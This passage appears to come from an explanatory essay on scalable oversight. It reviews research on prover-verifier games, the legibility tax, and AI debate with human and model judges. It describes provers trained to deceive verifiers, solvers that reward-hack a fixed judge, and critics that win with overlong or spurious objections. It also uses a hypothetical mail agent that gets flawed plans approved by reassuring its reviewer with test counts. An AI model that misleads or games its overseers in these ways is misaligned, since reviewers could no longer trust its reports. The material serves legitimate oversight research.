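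The model kept only about half of the improvement it would have gained from training on right answers alone, though. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its final accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for training on right answers alone. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. Grade-school maths no longer challenges leading models, so we can infer little from these figures about the size of the tax today.

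### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of the tax arose because the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that had to convince the verifier. Kim and Lee therefore split these tasks between two models. They train a *solver* only to get the right answer. A *translator* must then rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

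With this method, accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. Kim and Lee's version of ordinary prover-verifier training reached only 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the method's benefit, because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, and they say this may also have hurt its performance. The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

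Separating the solver from the translator resembles separating a decider from an explainer, and it raises the same question about what the explainer should do when the decision is wrong. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a translator trained only to make answers convincing would defend all of those mistakes. Kim and Lee's training therefore lowers the translator's reward when it makes a wrong answer more convincing than its other attempts do. A developer can do this only during training, on problems whose answers she knows.

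### Why retraining the verifier matters

Both of the prover's roles require it to learn what the verifier will accept, and because the roles share one model, what it learns in one is available in the other. Some of this knowledge stays useful for longer than the rest. For example, if the verifier tends to miss errors in the last line of a solution, the deceptive role can exploit this only until the next verifier trains on examples of such errors. The helpful role can keep putting each step on its own line if that helps the verifier follow the solution.

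With the mail agent, the verifier would train on many flawed plans that open with a list of passing tests. It would stop giving credit for the list, so the agent would have to address deleted messages. The reviewer would benefit without any training of her own, because the agent would no longer be rewarded for reassuring her with test counts.

She would still have the weakness. If the agent later had a reason to get a flawed plan approved, the test counts would persuade her as easily as before, and the agent would have had practice from playing the deceptive role. Nobody can return her to her original state each round and train her on thousands of new examples. She may also make mistakes with a good procedure, since a person may misjudge even a prescribed check, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

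The verifier is also only a rough stand-in for her. It reads every line and doesn't tire, so training against it gives the agent no reason to put the fault in the first paragraph. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, without assigning the prover a role. The verifier became harder to fool, but people in a pilot study judged the solutions no more accurately. In the same pilot, people became less accurate at judging the deceptive prover's solutions over successive rounds. The pilot had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected both results.

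The need for known answers limits the method most. A developer could train the agent on old mail changes whose faults are now known, and hope that it explains new changes just as clearly. Kirchner and colleagues suggest relying on this kind of carry-over but did not test it. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argue that the protocol behind this training also has important theoretical limitations.

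### A second AI that argues back

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and each earns a reward if the judge chooses its side. The method doesn't require retraining the judge or knowing the correct answers. It assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose a second AI, the critic, has the mail agent's user model and earns a reward whenever the reviewer rejects a plan. The agent tells her only that all tests passed. The user model indicates that she can't read the log, so the critic describes the fault in plain words. Her confidence in the flawed plan then falls from 60% to 13%, as in the earlier example, without her having to think of the fault herself.

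But the critic earns the same reward for getting a sound plan rejected. Suppose the plan has a harmless oddity that looks just like a fault to her. If the critic mentions it, her confidence again falls to 13%. The agent can reply with evidence that it is harmless. If she thinks such evidence is nine times as likely for a sound plan as for a flawed one, her confidence rises to 57% and she approves. If she thinks it is only four and a half times as likely, her confidence reaches 40% and she rejects the sound plan. So debate helps her only if she can tell a valid rebuttal from an invalid one.

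In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method. A Gemini language model wrote solutions to competition-style maths problems and, in a second role, criticised them. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed the same throughout, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

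Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the right answers. The judge's longer reliability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training.

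The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A word limit is a crude remedy, since some faults take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

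A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the mail critic were a copy of the agent, it might miss the same faults the agent does.

### Debates in front of people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate on 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technical subject was true, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. In one experiment, they then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In another, a single copy argued for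 one of the statements, sometimes the false one, and participants could question the model.

| | One adviser (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Gave up a right answer | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Gave up a wrong answer | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Average confidence | 57% → 73% | 58% → 68% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. The single adviser changed people's minds about equally often whether they had been right or wrong, and left them much more confident. Debate corrected a similar share of wrong answers but led far fewer people to give up right ones, which seems to have been its main advantage over the adviser.

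The final accuracy is less impressive. Random choice would give 50%, and the nine-point gap between the two groups after the exchange could easily be due to chance in samples this small. Among the 45 debate participants who began with a false belief about the general subject, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with a single adviser.

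One objection to debate is that both sides can appeal to the same weakness in the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied what happens when one side does. They had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and offered them a bonus for naming the culprit. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote the arguments of one side, sometimes the truthful one and sometimes the other, to play on a common weakness such as a preference for longer answers or trust in technical language.

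The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models, so a random attempt at such rhetoric would probably have less effect. Their estimate also combines debates where the truthful side used the rewriting with debates where its opponent did, so it doesn't show which side gained more. They never let both sides use these techniques at once. If both did, the effects might cancel out, or the judge might pay less attention to the evidence.

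Using several judges could make knowledge of one person's weaknesses less useful. After their experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted participants' answers into groups of three and weighted each vote by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But a group protects less against weaknesses its members share, such as a preference for longer answers, which many people may have.

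### Which side gains more from knowing the judge?

None of these experiments gave the AIs a user model of an individual judge. Carro and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs beforehand but did not share the answers with the debaters. So the results can show only whether related advantages, such as greater skill at persuasion, help the honest side more than the dishonest side.

Some results favour the honest side. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judge more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment with the opposite result when judges had a single adviser. They agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Persuasive skill may therefore help the judge when the adviser has an opponent,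 at least when the honest side can quote evidence. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 study, suggests another advantage for honesty, although a sincere debater can still be wrong.

Other results suggest that the dishonest side gains at least as much. The techniques that Liu and colleagues tested could move verdicts towards an innocent suspect's accuser as well as towards the truthful side. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier did not become harder to fool from one round of training to the next. They suspect that the deceptive prover could simulate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings. If the first explanation is right, a very accurate model of the verifier helped deception more than honesty, even though the verifier was retrained.

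The judge's own ability matters too. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that when language models played a debate game, the overseeing player did better as its general capability rose, while greater capability did not help the player trying to deceive it. A human reviewer doesn't improve with each new generation of models, and replacing her with a weaker AI is not a reliable solution. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but it did not significantly improve most of the other judges and made some small models less accurate.

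The results support giving an explainer an opponent or a verifier that learns, but they don't show that a better user model favours honesty. A better model probably does favour honesty when it helps the honest side find something the judge can check herself. Since its user model shows that the reviewer understands the phone app, the mail critic can suggest that she delete several messages on her phone and check whether any reappear on the desktop. If one does, the agent will find it hard to argue that the plan is sound. But if the fault showed up only in server logs, she could not test what either AI told her, and a better model of her might help both equally.
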